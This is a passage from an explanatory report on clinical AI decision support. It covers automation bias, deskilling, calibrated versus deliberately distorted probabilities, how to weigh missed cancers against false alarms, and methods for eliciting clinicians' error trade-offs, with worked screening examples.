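Withholding bad advice recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap from the original 62% was not statistically significant. False alarms returned to their original level, but missed cases stayed about 11 points higher, a significant increase. Clinicians who received no advice on a condition left it untreated more often than clinicians who had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the worse error in this illness.

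On these figures, withholding bad advice is still better than showing it, because it lowers the false alarm rate by 14 percentage points with about the same number of missed cases. Withholding it is worse than having no AI, whatever the value of R. But the table leaves out the AI's other 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time and may have helped. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which advice was bad, and would probably show more bad advice or hide more good advice.

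Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions on the screen may have drawn their attention away from conditions whose predictions were hidden. Missed cases rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only two among those who had, so practice may help. But the study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

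The finding weakens the evidence from simulations of case splitting, including the tests of CoDoC on old records. The doctors in those records were never told that a program had declined to decide. If being told this leads doctors to miss more disease, the records overstate how well doctors would handle the cases passed to them.

### Following wrong advice

Radiologists who on average give advice too little weight can still make errors by following it. The best-known demonstration in mammography is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next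 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done unaided. A wrong rating also doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled.

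The conflict with automation neglect is smaller than it looks. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities, and their training materials had included figures on the AI's accuracy. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen the AI give ten correct answers in a row, and they had to choose between neighbouring categories, where a small influence is enough to change the choice.

A newer study in *Radiology* used 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI had missed a cancer and 14 where it had raised a false alarm. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that radiologists working without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity on the cancers it had missed than those using it. The lower sensitivity with the AI is a fall in s₀ in the formula for the pair. If software misses 12 of 60 cancers and a doctor alone would find six of those 12, then at the same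 ratio a doctor using the software would find only four or five.

False marks have the opposite effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries. On scans with a false mark, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, which is too few to conclude that experience gives complete protection, and it did not in Dratsch's experiment.

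All these studies include far more machine errors than a radiologist would meet in practice. In another experiment, six readers used an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers take the result to show the direction of the bias, not how often it occurs in screening. In the earlier hypothetical programme, by contrast, setting A misses 12 cancers among 10,000 people, or about one in every 830 images. Laboratory studies may therefore understate how much a radiologist trusts the machine after several hundred correct all-clears in a row.

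### Losing unaided skill

Regular use of software might also make doctors worse when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced software for finding polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

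A loss of six points among experienced doctors within months would be serious, but the study compared two periods without a control group of centres that never adopted the software, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the fall. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, which nobody knows. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to having help, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

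Trainees may respond differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study covered only six endoscopists, so individual differences could account for the result. Software that points out polyps could plausibly teach beginners what to look for while making experts less attentive.

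Any loss of skill matters most where a doctor is supposed to check the software or take over from it. A hospital that measures its doctors' sensitivity only before introducing the software may be using an outdated figure.

### Distorting the probabilities on purpose

If doctors misread a machine's probabilities in a predictable way, a designer could change the numbers to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this outside the clinic. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then presented the AI's confidence as higher than it was. This improved people's final answers in four tasks with hundreds of participants.

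For the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, whose b was 0.26, the designer would have to raise the strength of the AI's evidence to the power of 1/0.26, or about 3.8. For a finding that 10% of patients have, an AI that puts the probability at 30% would have to display about 95%. This exaggeration would correct only the weight radiologists give the advice. They would still ignore its overlap with their own reading, so when the advice moved them the wrong way, it would move them much further than before.

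A 2026 proposal builds the cost ratio into the number itself. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a display that turns a true probability q into

R × q / (R × q + 1 − q).

At R = 83, a patient with a 1.2% risk of cancer would appear as 50%, so the doctor could flag anyone above 50% without remembering that the right threshold is 1.2%. Gans generally argues against this because training a model on weighted errors can make it lose distinctions between patients that no later adjustment can recover. It is usually better to train the model to give calibrated probabilities and apply R afterwards. Weighted training is better only when users find probabilities so hard to use that a simpler output more than makes up for the loss. The argument is theoretical, and no experiment with doctors has tested when this happens.

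*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) makes a case for training people with a program that misstates its certainty. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with a program that was right 94% of the time, but different groups saw its certainty displayed differently. Only the group that saw its certainty understated was better calibrated when working alone afterwards. That group had become less overconfident in general, but was no better than the others at telling the cells apart. Vodrahalli's team improved decisions by overstating the program's certainty, so a display that improves immediate decisions might make a trainee more overconfident.

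The effect of any distortion may also wear off. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose confidence was higher when it was less accurate. If doctors learned to discount an exaggerated score, the designer would face the original problem again, and the doctors might reasonably stop believing the hospital's other numbers too.

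*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects secretly distorting the probability and recommends keeping the calibrated value available and disclosing any change to it. A detection aid could do this by showing the true risk next to a separate recommendation that applies the hospital's R. A doctor who sees only "50%", and doesn't know that it stands for a risk of 1.2%, can't apply a different R or tell the patient her actual risk.

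## Whose view of missed cases and false alarms should count

Before a hospital's software can weigh missed cases against false alarms, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. In the worked example of 10,000 screened people, setting B is better than setting A for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than about 83 false alarms, and worse for everyone else. Clinicians, patients and the screening programme all have a claim to choose the number, and they might well choose different ones.

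### The clinicians' claim

Clinicians can undo the benefit of a setting they disagree with. Suppose the software marks every patient with a cancer risk above 1.2%, which suits an R of 83, but the radiologist's R is 20, which suits a threshold of 4.8%. This radiologist regards a mark on a patient with a 2% risk as a mistake and may trust the other marks less too. A more sensitive setting can then find fewer cancers, as in the earlier calculation. Radiologists whose R is higher than the software's can't treat an unmarked image as clear, so they have to search it as carefully as before. Setting the software to the radiologist's own values avoids both problems.

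Clinicians see many more missed cases and false alarms than any patient does. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, mention the view that how clinicians weigh these errors should count because they request the tests and best understand the tests' drawbacks.

But the argument from use only shows that clinicians must be willing to work with the setting. If the hospital explained the setting to them, they might accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. The argument also doesn't apply when software clears images by itself, because no clinician is there to ignore it. And radiologists disagree with each other, so if each had a personal setting, whether a patient was recalled would depend on who was working that day.

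### The patients' claim

Missed cases and false alarms both happen to patients, who differ in how much each would hurt them. For *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 women who had had a false alarm. Seven of them (5%) called it the worst thing they had ever experienced, while most remembered it as one of many minor stresses, so any single R will be wrong for some of these women.

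If the software gives a calibrated probability, the hospital can respect such differences by applying a different threshold to each patient. It would recall a woman with a 1% risk of cancer if her R is 200 (a threshold of 0.5%), but not if her R is 50 (a threshold of 2%).

People may not know in advance how they will react to a false alarm. In the interviews, 98% of the women who had one said they would attend another screening, but *The WISDOM Study* reports that a single false positive can reduce later attendance by 37% and cause distress for up to three years. The two figures come from different settings, but stated intentions are probably the weaker evidence. A patient's choice also affects other patients, since someone at very low risk who wants a colonoscopy takes an appointment that a person at higher risk may need sooner.

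### The programme's claim

A single public standard gives two women with the same risk the same treatment, whichever radiologist reads their mammograms. The public can also debate a published ratio. In the Swedish and German screening studies, the researchers based their thresholds largely on workload, so nobody outside could object to the R those thresholds implied. A programme is also better placed than a doctor with one patient to consider the burden on people still waiting for an appointment.

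A public standard, however, gives people with unusual preferences something they did not want, and a programme with a tight budget has a reason to understate the harm of missed cases. Standardising the wrong thing can also do harm. *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises a study of pneumonia diagnoses on 5.5 million chest X-rays from US veterans' hospitals. Radiologists who are worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones have good reason to diagnose more people, because they are less sure whom they can safely send home. When the researchers simulated a fixed threshold that ignored these differences in skill, unnecessary diagnoses fell, but missed cases rose so much that the overall result was worse. A programme should therefore standardise R and let recall rates vary with skill.

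The three claims can be partly reconciled. A programme could publish a default R, explain it to its radiologists, and let patients adjust it within limits that protect everyone else's access. The programme would still have to choose the default, and the obvious way to do that is to ask people.

### What patients and professionals say they would accept

People asked how many false alarms they would accept usually accept a great many. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of 479 American women who had not had breast cancer. Asked how many false positives would be reasonable for each life saved, 63% accepted 500 or more and 37% accepted 10,000 or more. The researchers put the actual number between 30 and 200. Inexperience with false alarms does not seem to explain these answers, because 39% of the women who had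 had a biopsy for a false alarm also accepted 10,000 or more.

In London, Boone's team asked 75 patients and 50 professionals, including radiologists, surgeons and nurses, to choose between two versions of CT colonography, a CT scan for cancers and polyps in the bowel. One was the standard scan, and the other was an imaginary "enhanced" scan with a sensitivity 10 percentage points higher but a lower specificity. The researchers varied the enhanced scan's specificity to find the point at which each participant no longer thought the extra detections worth the extra false alarms. The table gives the median number of extra false alarms accepted for each extra detection, with the range for the middle half of participants in brackets.

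| Extra detection | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| One cancer | 4,250 (2,750 to more than 4,250) | 1,250 (750 to 2,250) |
| One person with polyps | 22 (6 to 26) | 6 (2 to 10) |

These numbers are estimates of R. (The polyp figures are calculated by applying the fall in specificity to everyone screened. Applying it only to people without polyps would give about 17 and 4.5.) For cancer, the patients' median implies that anyone with a risk above about 0.02% should have a colonoscopy, compared with 0.08% for the professionals.

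A European experiment with 1,018 women gives a much smaller number. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports that over 60% of them would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting a cancer, or about seven false alarms per cancer. This is a minimum, because women who accepted that trade-off might also have accepted many more false alarms per cancer.

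### Why the exchange rates vary so much

Part of the variation comes from measuring false alarms against different benefits. Schwartz asked about false alarms per life saved, but Boone and colleagues cite the figure of 500 as if it were per missed cancer found. Finding a cancer does not always save a life. If one life were saved for every ten extra cancers found, 500 false alarms per life would be 50 per cancer, and 10,000 per life would be 1,000 per cancer. In the earlier example, a woman with an R of 50 would prefer setting A and one with an R of 1,000 would prefer setting B, so confusing the two units could change the choice of setting.

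The exchange rate also depends on prevalence. For ten more points of sensitivity, participants in the colonography experiment gave up a median of 45 points of specificity for cancer and 15 for polyps. That is three times as much for cancer, but the resulting exchange rate was 375 times as high (2,250 against 6). The rest of the difference arises because the researchers assumed that polyps were 125 times as common as cancer. Participants saw both percentages and counts. If they responded mainly to the percentages, the figure of 2,250 depends more on the assumed prevalence than on their values.

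The range of options also limited the answers. The worst scan had a specificity of 10%, which meant 4,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer. Of the 72 patients who completed the experiment, 27 would have accepted even more, compared with only three of the 50 professionals. Participants who chose the worst scan saw extra slides about the harms of false alarms, and about a third of them then set a limit. Describing the harms earlier or more vividly might well have lowered the figures further.

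A false alarm on CT colonography leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that this perforates the bowel in about one person in 500. At 4,250 false alarms per cancer, the median patient was accepting eight or nine perforations to find one more cancer. The same patient should prefer to skip the CT scan and go straight to colonoscopy. Among 5,000 people, ten have cancer and the standard scan misses 1.5 of them on average. If colonoscopy finds every cancer, sending everyone to it without a scan would add about 3,160 false alarms for each extra cancer found, well below the 4,250 this patient accepts. That preference is defensible, since some countries screen with colonoscopy, but few participants can have worked through these consequences before they answered.

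Questions about false alarms may also leave out overdiagnosis, the harm that matters more to people. Only 7% of the women in Schwartz's survey knew that some breast cancers grow too slowly ever to affect a woman's health. After a short explanation of DCIS, an early form of breast cancer that may never spread, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening, compared with 38% for false positives. A survey that measures R without asking about overdiagnosis could therefore lead a programme to choose a lower threshold than the women surveyed would want.

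In these surveys, patients and professionals both considered a missed cancer far worse than a false alarm, and in the one direct comparison, patients accepted more false alarms than professionals did. The surveys are weaker evidence of how large these differences are, so a programme should not copy the figure of 4,250 into its software.

### The same colonoscopy trials, three recommendations

Colonoscopy shows how experts weigh errors when they have to make a recommendation. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, while detection software highlights possible polyps on the live video. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. With the software, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients,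 compared with 36.7% without it. They found advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% of patients, compared with 11.5%. They also found polyps that could not become cancer in 34.0% of patients, compared with 28.8%, and removing those does not benefit the patient.

None of the trials measured cancers or deaths, so researchers simulated ten years of follow-up for 100,000 people in their sixties. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

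| | Without software | With software | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On the central estimates, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer avoided, and about 320 for each death avoided. The burden is much more certain than the benefit. The simulation also assumes that finding more adenomas prevents cancer as much as it did before the software existed. Clinical experts who advised the English health service doubted this. They said that doctors who found more adenomas in the older studies probably had better technique and saw more of the bowel, and that software does not improve either.

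A newer trial supports that doubt. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared colonoscopy with and without software in 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals whose endoscopists already found many adenomas. The software mainly helped them find adenomas of 5 mm or less. They found about as many advanced adenomas with the software (0.26 per patient) as without it (0.24), and removed harmless polyps from a similar share of patients (4.6% with the software and 4.1% without).

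The effect on follow-up depended on whose guidelines the researchers applied. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group were assigned a three-to-five-year follow-up interval, compared with 7.2% of the others. Under European guidelines, which have only a three-year category for intensive follow-up, the figures were 18.4% and 17.9%. Professional societies could therefore reduce part of the follow-up burden by changing their guidelines.

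Three expert bodies used the same simulation in 2025 and reached different conclusions:

- The *BMJ* panel made a weak recommendation against routine use. Its guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), gives the reason that the benefits are small and uncertain while many patients are likely to bear the burdens. Three of the panel's 21 members were patients.
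- The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* cites very low certainty about cancers and deaths, though the panel accepted that finding more adenomas is an important indirect sign of benefit. Clinicians "should not feel obligated" to use the software, AGA adds.
- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to six. It chose the panel from its own members with expertise in colonoscopy, and excluded those with financial interests in the products from voting.

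In an article in The Hospitalist (2025), Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who did not work on its guideline, says that when the evidence of benefit is uncertain, "underlying values are critical". Values are a large part of why the panels differed, but the panels also answered slightly different questions. The *BMJ* panel considered patients with symptoms as well as those having screening or surveillance, and left costs for a later update. The European panel considered only screening and surveillance. The AGA panel also weighed the demand on resources.

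The most direct conflict is over what patients want. The European majority believed that most well-informed patients would favour the software, while six members voted for the option that most would not. Neither panel had a study of patients' preferences about this software, so both had to guess. Researchers could settle at least this part of the dispute by asking patients.

If the colonography answers are any guide, most patients would accept the extra follow-up. Even if the modelled benefit had only a one-in-ten chance of being real, and the software otherwise had no effect on cancer, the expected number of people in follow-up would be about 580 for each cancer avoided. In the colonography experiment, the median professional accepted 1,250 unnecessary colonoscopies per cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250. Either people's stated tolerance is much too high, or the panels that declined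 to recommend the software were applying a far lower R than the public would.

In England, NICE, which advises the health service on what to pay for, has taken the programme's point of view. It allows hospitals to use six of these systems for four years while the manufacturers collect evidence, including on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (NICE, 2026) estimates that each system has about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at the usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of life in full health. The committee noted that its economic model left out some of the cost of extra follow-up, and that small changes in the assumptions could reverse the result. Manufacturers, doctors and patients can dispute those assumptions because NICE published them, which is the main advantage of a public standard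 even when the evidence is this weak.

### Legal liability

Clinicians' decisions may not reflect even their own view of what is best for patients. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a self-interested reason to recall more people, because a patient with a missed cancer may sue, while a healthy woman who has had an unnecessary second mammogram usually has little to sue over.

Suppose a radiologist and a patient agree that a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, but the risk of a lawsuit makes it as bad as 100 for the radiologist. The radiologist then acts as if R were 100 and prefers setting B, although A is better for the patient. Setting B lowers the radiologist's legal risk, but the patient has to go through the extra false alarms.

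Software may strengthen this effect by leaving a record. If a radiologist dismisses a mark and the spot turns out to be a cancer, a lawyer can show the court that the software had found it. If the software missed the cancer too, the radiologist can use that as a defence. Both possibilities encourage radiologists to agree with the machine, whatever threshold someone else has chosen. A lax setting also gives them more marks to dismiss, and each dismissal carries a small legal risk. A published standard might help, because a radiologist who followed it could cite it in court.

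The pneumonia study estimates that radiologists treat a missed case as about 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Microeconomic Insights mentions external incentives as one possible source of the weights radiologists apply, so the estimate could reflect some fear of lawsuits as well as concern for patients.

In the colonography experiment, professionals accepted fewer false alarms than patients did, which seems to contradict this account. But they were choosing between imaginary scans and could not be sued for their answers, so they may be more cautious at work. A hospital that wants to follow clinicians' medical judgement should probably not assume that their recall decisions reflect it, especially where lawsuits are common.

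### Comparing systems when people disagree about R

Disagreement about R does not always prevent agreement about which system to buy. *Net benefit* lets each person compare systems using their own R:

net benefit = true positives − (false alarms / R).

Net benefit is measured in cancers found. At R = 50, setting A finds 48 cancers and raises about 298 false alarms, which count as six cancers lost, so its net benefit is 42.0. Setting A is therefore worth as much as a test that finds 42 cancers with no false alarms. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) write the formula per person screened and multiply the false alarms by t/(1 − t), where t is the probability threshold. Since t = 1/(1 + R), that factor equals 1/R.

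A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, along with lines for flagging everybody and flagging nobody. A system is useful only where its curve is above both lines. For the programme of 10,000 people with 60 cancers, flagging nobody always scores zero, and the other options score as follows:

| R | Threshold | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 18.2 | −25.5 | −934.0 |
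| 50 | 2.0% | 42.0 | 38.1 | −138.8 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 45.0 | 46.0 | −39.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 47.7 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| 4,250 | 0.02% | 47.9 | 53.8 | 57.7 |

Someone with an R of 10 would rather have no screening than setting B. Above an R of about 1,500, recalling everybody is better than either setting. If the professionals and patients in the colonography experiment applied their median ratios to this programme, they would disagree about whether to recall everybody. Both groups would prefer B to A, though, so a hospital choosing only between those two settings would not need to decide whose view counts.

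The area under the ROC curve cannot show this. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* points out that this measure weights the two errors automatically, regardless of what patients or doctors think. The table uses two fixed settings, but for software with an adjustable threshold, each point on the decision curve uses the threshold that suits that R. Poor calibration therefore lowers the curve, as it should, because it would also harm patients.

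Net benefit leaves out some of what people care about. It counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success, and it excludes the radiologist's time unless the analyst subtracts a penalty for it.

Scores also cannot simply be added up across people with different ratios, as Millard and colleagues show. Setting A makes the same errors at R = 50 and R = 100, but its score rises from 42.0 to 45.0 only because each false alarm counts for less.

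Suppose half of a programme's patients have an R of 50 and the other half an R of 150. Measured in cancers found, B is 3.9 worse than A at the lower ratio and 2.7 better at the higher one, so A is better on average. Measured in false alarms avoided, B is 197 worse at the lower ratio and 403 better at the higher one, so B is better on average. The first calculation assumes that finding a cancer is worth the same to every patient, and the second assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for every patient. Data on the software's errors cannot show which assumption is right. The programme could avoid averaging across patients by applying each patient's own R, but then two women with the same risk would get different treatment.

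## Asking clinicians how they weigh errors

A hospital that wants its clinicians' view of missed cases and false alarms to count has to find out what that view is. *Elicitation* means asking a person questions to learn how much weight they give one error relative to the other. The obvious question is how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, but few people can answer it well.

### Why the direct question works badly

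Clinicians weigh benefits against harms all the time, but *How do physicians decide to treat* points out that they often do so intuitively, without numbers. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people which error was worse in cancer diagnosis, and then how much worse. All ten thought that missing a cancer was worse, but none could put a number on it with full confidence. A radiologist who says that missing a cancer is 100 times worse than a false alarm may not realise that this means recalling women with a 1% chance of cancer.

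Asking about risk is somewhat easier. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. For him, R is 4. This works less well in screening, where the thresholds are low. Moving the threshold from 1% to 2% roughly halves R, but most people don't have a firm sense of the difference between those risks.

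Comparison questions avoid both problems. In the earlier hypothetical programme of 10,000 people, a clinician who prefers setting B to setting A must have an R above 83, but never has to name a number. More generally, if one system finds d more cancers than another and raises f more false alarms, a clinician's R is above f/d if they prefer the first system and below f/d if they prefer the second. A few well-chosen comparisons can therefore place R between two values.

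### Metric elicitation

In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method with proofs. A metric here is the formula that scores a classifier, and *metric elicitation* means asking a person as few questions as possible to find the formula that matches their preferences.

The method describes each classifier by its true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN), as shares of all patients. The two errors follow from these once the prevalence is known. In the simplest version, the clinician's score for a classifier is

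m₁ × TP + m₀ × TN,

and R is m₁/m₀. With these weights, the best classifier flags every patient whose probability of disease is at least m₀/(m₁ + m₀). This equals 1/(1 + R), the threshold formula from before, so finding the clinician's favourite threshold also gives R.

The best achievable combinations of TP and TN form a curve, which is the ROC curve in different units. Moving along it from the strictest threshold to the laxest, the clinician's score rises to a single peak and then falls. The algorithm looks for that peak:

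1. Divide the range of possible weights into four equal parts, which gives five points including the two ends.
2. Work out the best classifier at each point.
3. Ask the clinician to compare each classifier with the next one along, which takes four questions.
4. Keep the half of the range that contains the peak, and start again until the range is narrow enough.

Each round doubles the precision, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate. They express the weights as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Narrowing the range of possible angles to 0.02 radians (about one degree) takes seven rounds, or 28 questions. Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), notes that three questions per round are enough, which reduces the total to 21.

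The simple version assumes that R is constant, so that the tenth missed cancer is as bad as the first. Hiranandani and colleagues also cover scores that are ratios of two weighted sums, and the thesis adds quadratic scores. All of these depend only on the counts of errors, so a clinician who thinks it worse to miss a cancer in a woman of 45 than in one of 90 cannot express that.

The proofs assume that clinicians answer wrongly only when they consider the two classifiers nearly equal. The resulting error in the weights grows with the square root of the smallest difference that clinicians can judge reliably.

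The theory also assumes that patients' scores vary smoothly, but a real test set allows only a limited number of settings. In trials with simulated answers on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases and another dataset of 19,020, a tolerance of 0.02 radians was too tight for both, and the search often got stuck at the nearest available setting. On the larger dataset, the method recovered all 28 sets of weights to within 0.11 radians.

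Angles are a poor scale for a large R, so that is less precise than it sounds. If a clinician's true R is 7, an error of 0.11 radians could give an estimate anywhere from about 4 to 31. An R of 83 is just 0.012 radians from the angle that represents caring only about missed cases.

### A worked search

For screening, halving the range of R on a logarithmic scale makes more sense, because each answer then narrows the range by the same proportion. The midpoint on this scale is the square root of the product of the range's ends, so a search between 1 and 256 starts at 16. If R is constant, each halving takes only one question.

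In this example, a radiologist chooses settings for the programme of 10,000 people. Each question offers two settings, one of which finds six more cancers but raises more false alarms.

| Extra false alarms for six more cancers | False alarms per extra cancer | Radiologist accepts? | R lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 16 | Yes | 16 and 256 |
| 384 | 64 | Yes | 64 and 256 |
| 768 | 128 | No | 64 and 128 |
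| 543 | about 91 | No | 64 and 91 |

Three answers narrow the range for R from 256-fold to twofold, and a fourth narrows it to about 1.4-fold. This puts the radiologist's threshold for recall between 1.1% and 1.5%. Halving the range on an ordinary scale would have been much less precise for someone with a low R, since four answers could have left R anywhere between 1 and 17.

Even so, these four answers don't settle the choice between settings A and B, because the break-even figure of 83 lies between 64 and 91. A hospital with only those two settings should ask the radiologist which one they prefer. The longer search is useful when the threshold is adjustable, or when the hospital will need R again for the next program it buys.

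If the radiologist misreads the first question and says no, the search limits R to between 1 and 16, and no later answer can correct the mistake. Asking the first question again at the end, with the two settings swapped, would catch most such mistakes. Mistakes are more likely in the last questions, where the settings are close, but they affect the estimate of R less.

The same approach can measure other preferences. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) applies it to programs that may name several possible diagnoses when uncertain. One question compares a program that gives the right single answer 80% of the time with a more cautious one that does so 65% of the time and gives a pair containing the right answer another 20% of the time. On benchmark datasets, the search settled on the target value after the user had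 seen only a few cases. Lopes de Souza and colleagues warn that the cases must be varied. If the less cautious program is right in every case shown, everybody will prefer it, so their choice provides no information about how they weigh errors.

### The first user study

Ali and colleagues, including Hiranandani, were the first to try metric elicitation with real people. Their ten participants were 25 to 28 years old. Five had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some, and three didn't answer, so the study tested the questions rather than surveying clinicians. Participants saw the results of two computer systems for diagnosing breast cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts for 100 patients, and chose the one they would want their doctor to use. After the search finished, they answered 15 more randomly chosen comparisons as a check.

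The elicited R was 6 or 7 for six participants, about 2 for two, and about 31 for the other two. The true value for those last two could be anywhere from 20 to 63, because the search repeatedly halved the range of thresholds on a linear scale and stopped once the range was no wider than five percentage points. The search also could not have distinguished an R of 83 from an R of 1,000.

On average, the elicited weights predicted 91% of the check answers, and for nine of the ten participants they predicted more than 85%. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline, but we can estimate a rough one because the thesis describes the check pairs as random points around a centre. If the points were spread evenly in all directions, one system was better on both errors in about half the pairs, and any sensible R predicts the same choice for those pairs. Assuming R = 1 for a person whose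 true R is 7 would then still predict about 80% of the answers. Agreement of 91% is therefore only weak evidence that the method found the right R.

The participants' difficulties are more useful to anyone designing such questions. They were uncomfortable working out probabilities such as how likely a patient with cancer was to be labelled low risk. After a few rounds they ignored the bar charts, and some looked only at the two errors. They took longer to compare systems with similar results. Rounding to 100 patients made this worse, because two systems could show the same number of missed cases and differ only in false alarms. The thesis therefore recommends showing results for 10,000 patients or more.

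Most participants said they preferred the system with fewer missed cases. One tried to minimise missed cases, but not when the number of false alarms was very large. Anyone who always chose the system with fewer missed cases would have no finite R, and the search would run to the end of its range. Participants also asked for more information about the financial and emotional effects of a false alarm on a patient, and about the stage of the cancers.

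About 35% of the cases in this dataset were cancers. In the colonography experiment described earlier, the exchange rates people accepted depended heavily on how common the disease was. A hospital running a screening programme where 0.6% of people have cancer should therefore ask its clinicians using its own numbers rather than reuse an R of 7.

### Adding money and time

Two systems with identical errors may differ in price or speed. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) extend the method to such features. They fix the weight of one kind of correct answer and run a separate binary search for each of the other weights, including those for money and delay. A hospital could use this to learn how much a radiologist's reading time matters compared with a false alarm, which is the quantity t in the earlier deferral example.

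The number of questions rises in proportion to the number of features. The method took 120 questions with two classes and two added features, and 200 with three of each. That is too many for a busy clinician, but Bhateja and colleagues were aiming for a precision of 0.001, which is finer than necessary. With four halvings per weight and one question per halving, the smaller problem would take 12 questions.

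The method recovered the true weights almost exactly, but only on synthetic data, with simulated answers and an assumed curve for the trade-off between accuracy and cost. A hospital can only ask about products that exist, and these provide a few points rather than a smooth curve. The method also requires each feature to have a constant value per unit. Waiting time may not, since a one-minute delay may not matter at all while a one-day delay could matter a great deal.

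### Reward tables for skin cancer

In the main medical test of elicited preferences, researchers asked experts directly for numbers. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, first trained an ordinary image classifier on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions to distinguish melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition and four harmless kinds of lesion, including moles. On 1,511 new images, it recognised only 61.4% of melanomas, the deadlier of the two cancers.

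Three dermatologists then agreed on a *reward table*. It has a row for each true diagnosis and a column for each diagnosis the program might give, and each cell holds the points for that combination. Calling a melanoma a mole is penalized more heavily than calling a mole a melanoma. The table therefore implies how much worse one error is than another, even if nobody writes down the ratio. For a simpler choice between removing and dismissing a lesion, with invented numbers, suppose that removing a melanoma earns 10 points and dismissing one loses 30, while dismissing a mole earns 1 point and removing one loses 1. Dismissing a melanoma is then 40 points worse than the right decision and removing a mole is 2 points worse, so R is 20 and the threshold for removal is 4.8%.

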